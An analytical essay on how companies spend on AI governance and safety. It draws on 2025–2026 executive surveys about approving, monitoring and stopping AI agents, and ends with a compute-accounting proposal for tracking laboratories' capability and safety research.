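Ordinary companies' safety spending goes mostly on governance, and none of it on research into aligning models. Governance means approving new uses of AI, limiting what agents may do, monitoring them, and being able to stop them. Pollsters have mostly asked whether these controls exist, not what they cost.

EY conducted several of the newest surveys. In March it published a poll of technology companies, *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (EY, 2026), and CIO Dive reports the sample. In September it published a survey of large public companies (EY, 2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a larger survey that EY conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026) surveyed finance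 chiefs, and IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) surveyed executives in charge of AI.

| Survey | Who answered | A sign that controls lag |
|---|---|---|
| EY, published March 2026 | 500 business leaders in US technology | 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight |
| IBM, April–June 2026 | 1,667 executives in charge of AI, worldwide | 39% did not say that the right to make AI decisions was clearly defined and consistently applied |
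| Deloitte, May–June 2026 | 200 finance chiefs at large North American companies | 43% named too little visibility into AI tools or their use as a top challenge |
| EY, published September 2026 | 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies | 49% of those using agents had not adapted their governance to them |
| EY and Oxford Economics, reported December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 94% lacked full controls over most or all of their agents |

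Almost every large company now has an AI governance policy, but many cannot enforce it. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the companies EY surveyed in September had a formal policy, while 26 percent could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. More than a third had already had an AI incident with serious negative effects. Formal reviews of deployments seemed to help. Of the companies that conducted them, 92 percent found problems, and the findings changed some deployment decisions.

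Executives can look confident or worried depending on how a survey counts those who are only somewhat confident. In Deloitte's survey, 96 percent were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance. According to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78 percent of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days.

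All these sponsors sell help with governance, and they can set a standard that most companies fail. In EY's spring 2025 survey of 975 senior executives, 72 percent said their organizations had scaled AI across most or all of their initiatives, but EY found that only a third had proper controls for every part of its own framework. To be among the 6 percent with full controls in the December report, companies needed monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Far more had partial controls, with 65 percent able to stop an agent immediately. Because the two standards differ, the fall from a third to 6 percent does not mean that controls got worse.

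But sponsors' interests probably don't explain the whole gap. In another large survey, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Companies that adopted agents this fast are unlikely to have built all the controls in time.

Worry may also fail to lead to spending because the people who see the risks don't control the budget. Only 18 percent of the AI executives in IBM's survey had full control over AI investment. In Deloitte's survey, 51 percent of respondents named a lack of governance authority as an obstacle. Finance chiefs most often assigned responsibility for AI governance to the heads of security or information technology, and more of them named themselves than named the chief executive or the board.

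### Whether attention pays for adoption instead

Attention to AI may increase adoption more than spending on safety, because a demo that makes a chief executive fear an accident also advertises the product. Buying AI immediately eases the fear of falling behind rivals and may bring in revenue, but money spent on preventing an accident looks wasted if no accident happens.

Executives' survey answers support this argument. In IBM's survey, 71 percent thought their organization risked falling behind competitors in AI. Among the finance chiefs Deloitte surveyed, 59 percent named the pressure to deploy quickly while managing risk as their biggest governance challenge. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the decision-makers in EY's September survey knew of their organization bypassing its own governance to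 deploy AI faster. EY also found in 2025 that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other senior executives were, at a time when most of the companies already used AI widely.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. EY's March poll found that 85 percent of technology leaders put speed to market above "exhaustive" vetting, but few managers in any industry would want exhaustive vetting of everything. A single rushed project also counts as a bypass. Governance does slow companies down, so at least some of them follow it. Three quarters of IBM's respondents said governance, risk or compliance work delayed AI-driven action. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96 percent said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026).

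Defenders of governance reply that it protects AI adoption and will therefore grow with it. Raj Sharma, a senior EY partner, called it "a driver of trust, innovation, and market differentiation" in Insurance Journal (2025). His firm sells governance advice, but the argument makes sense regardless. A bank will not let an AI agent move money until someone can stop the agent, so it must spend more on controls as it adds agents.

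EY's survey with Oxford Economics offers some support. Among organizations with full controls, 54 percent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without a person's prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. Among organizations that had seen an agent act wrongly, 77 percent of those with full controls had stopped every wrong action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the rest. IBM similarly found that the executives with the best AI results were nearly four times as likely as others to say they could quickly pause or redirect their systems. Of those executives, 96 percent let AI outputs trigger actions automatically, compared with 40 percent of the others.

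These are correlations, and the group with full controls contained only about 105 organizations. A well-managed company may be good at both adoption and control without one causing the other. Executives also agree with the argument more often than they act on it. In another EY survey, 97 percent of executives called governance essential to getting value from AI in cybersecurity, but only 26 percent had fully integrated governance into the business units concerned, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

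If the reply is right, spending on controls could keep rising even after leaders stop worrying about AI, because they would need the controls to use it. But the spending might not make companies much safer. The companies with the strongest controls gave their agents the most freedom, and nearly a quarter of these companies could not say they had stopped every wrong action. A company that uses better controls to give agents riskier work may end up with about as much risk as before.

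Companies have also responded only to dangers that get in the way of a product. A retailer gains nothing from paying to reduce disinformation, and it can't do much about loss of control at a laboratory. The laboratories face the same incentive. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT safer and easier to sell, and better monitoring lets OpenAI go back to training its largest models. Superalignment was research for systems that did not yet exist, so no product depended on it, and its team lost the competition for chips.

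### No agreed way to count

No accounting standard defines safety spending. A laboratory could count human-feedback training as safety work, because it reduces harmful answers, or as product development, because customers prefer the result. Protecting a model from thieves could count as safety or as ordinary security. Two laboratories with identical budgets could therefore honestly report very different shares. American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it concerns safety.

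*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to track how companies use compute, though not how they spend money. Each company would record every computing job in a database, including its type, the chip-hours it used and the model involved. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, separate capability research from everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's examples, capability research takes 66 percent of compute at a laboratory that is not slowing down and 20 percent at one that is.

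Dean and Larsen warn that a company could cheat the basic version, for instance by mislabeling its work. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough for their main purpose, which is to show whether a laboratory has cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent. It would be a poor check on safety spending at Anthropic, where all safety work together used about 6 percent of research compute.

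Even perfect accounts would not show whether worry leads to spending. The surveys by EY, Deloitte and IBM each cover companies at a single point in time, so they cannot link a leader's fears in one year to the budget in the next. KPMG's finding that 48 percent of chief executives planned to spend more on cybersecurity is closer to such evidence, but these are only plans, and AI is just one of the reasons for them.

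Public records would allow a better test. A researcher could compare companies that first named AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2023 with similar companies that did not, counting the AI governance jobs each group advertised over the next three years. The two groups would also need to use similar amounts of AI, because a company that uses more AI will probably write more warnings and hire more people to manage it, regardless of how worried its leaders are.
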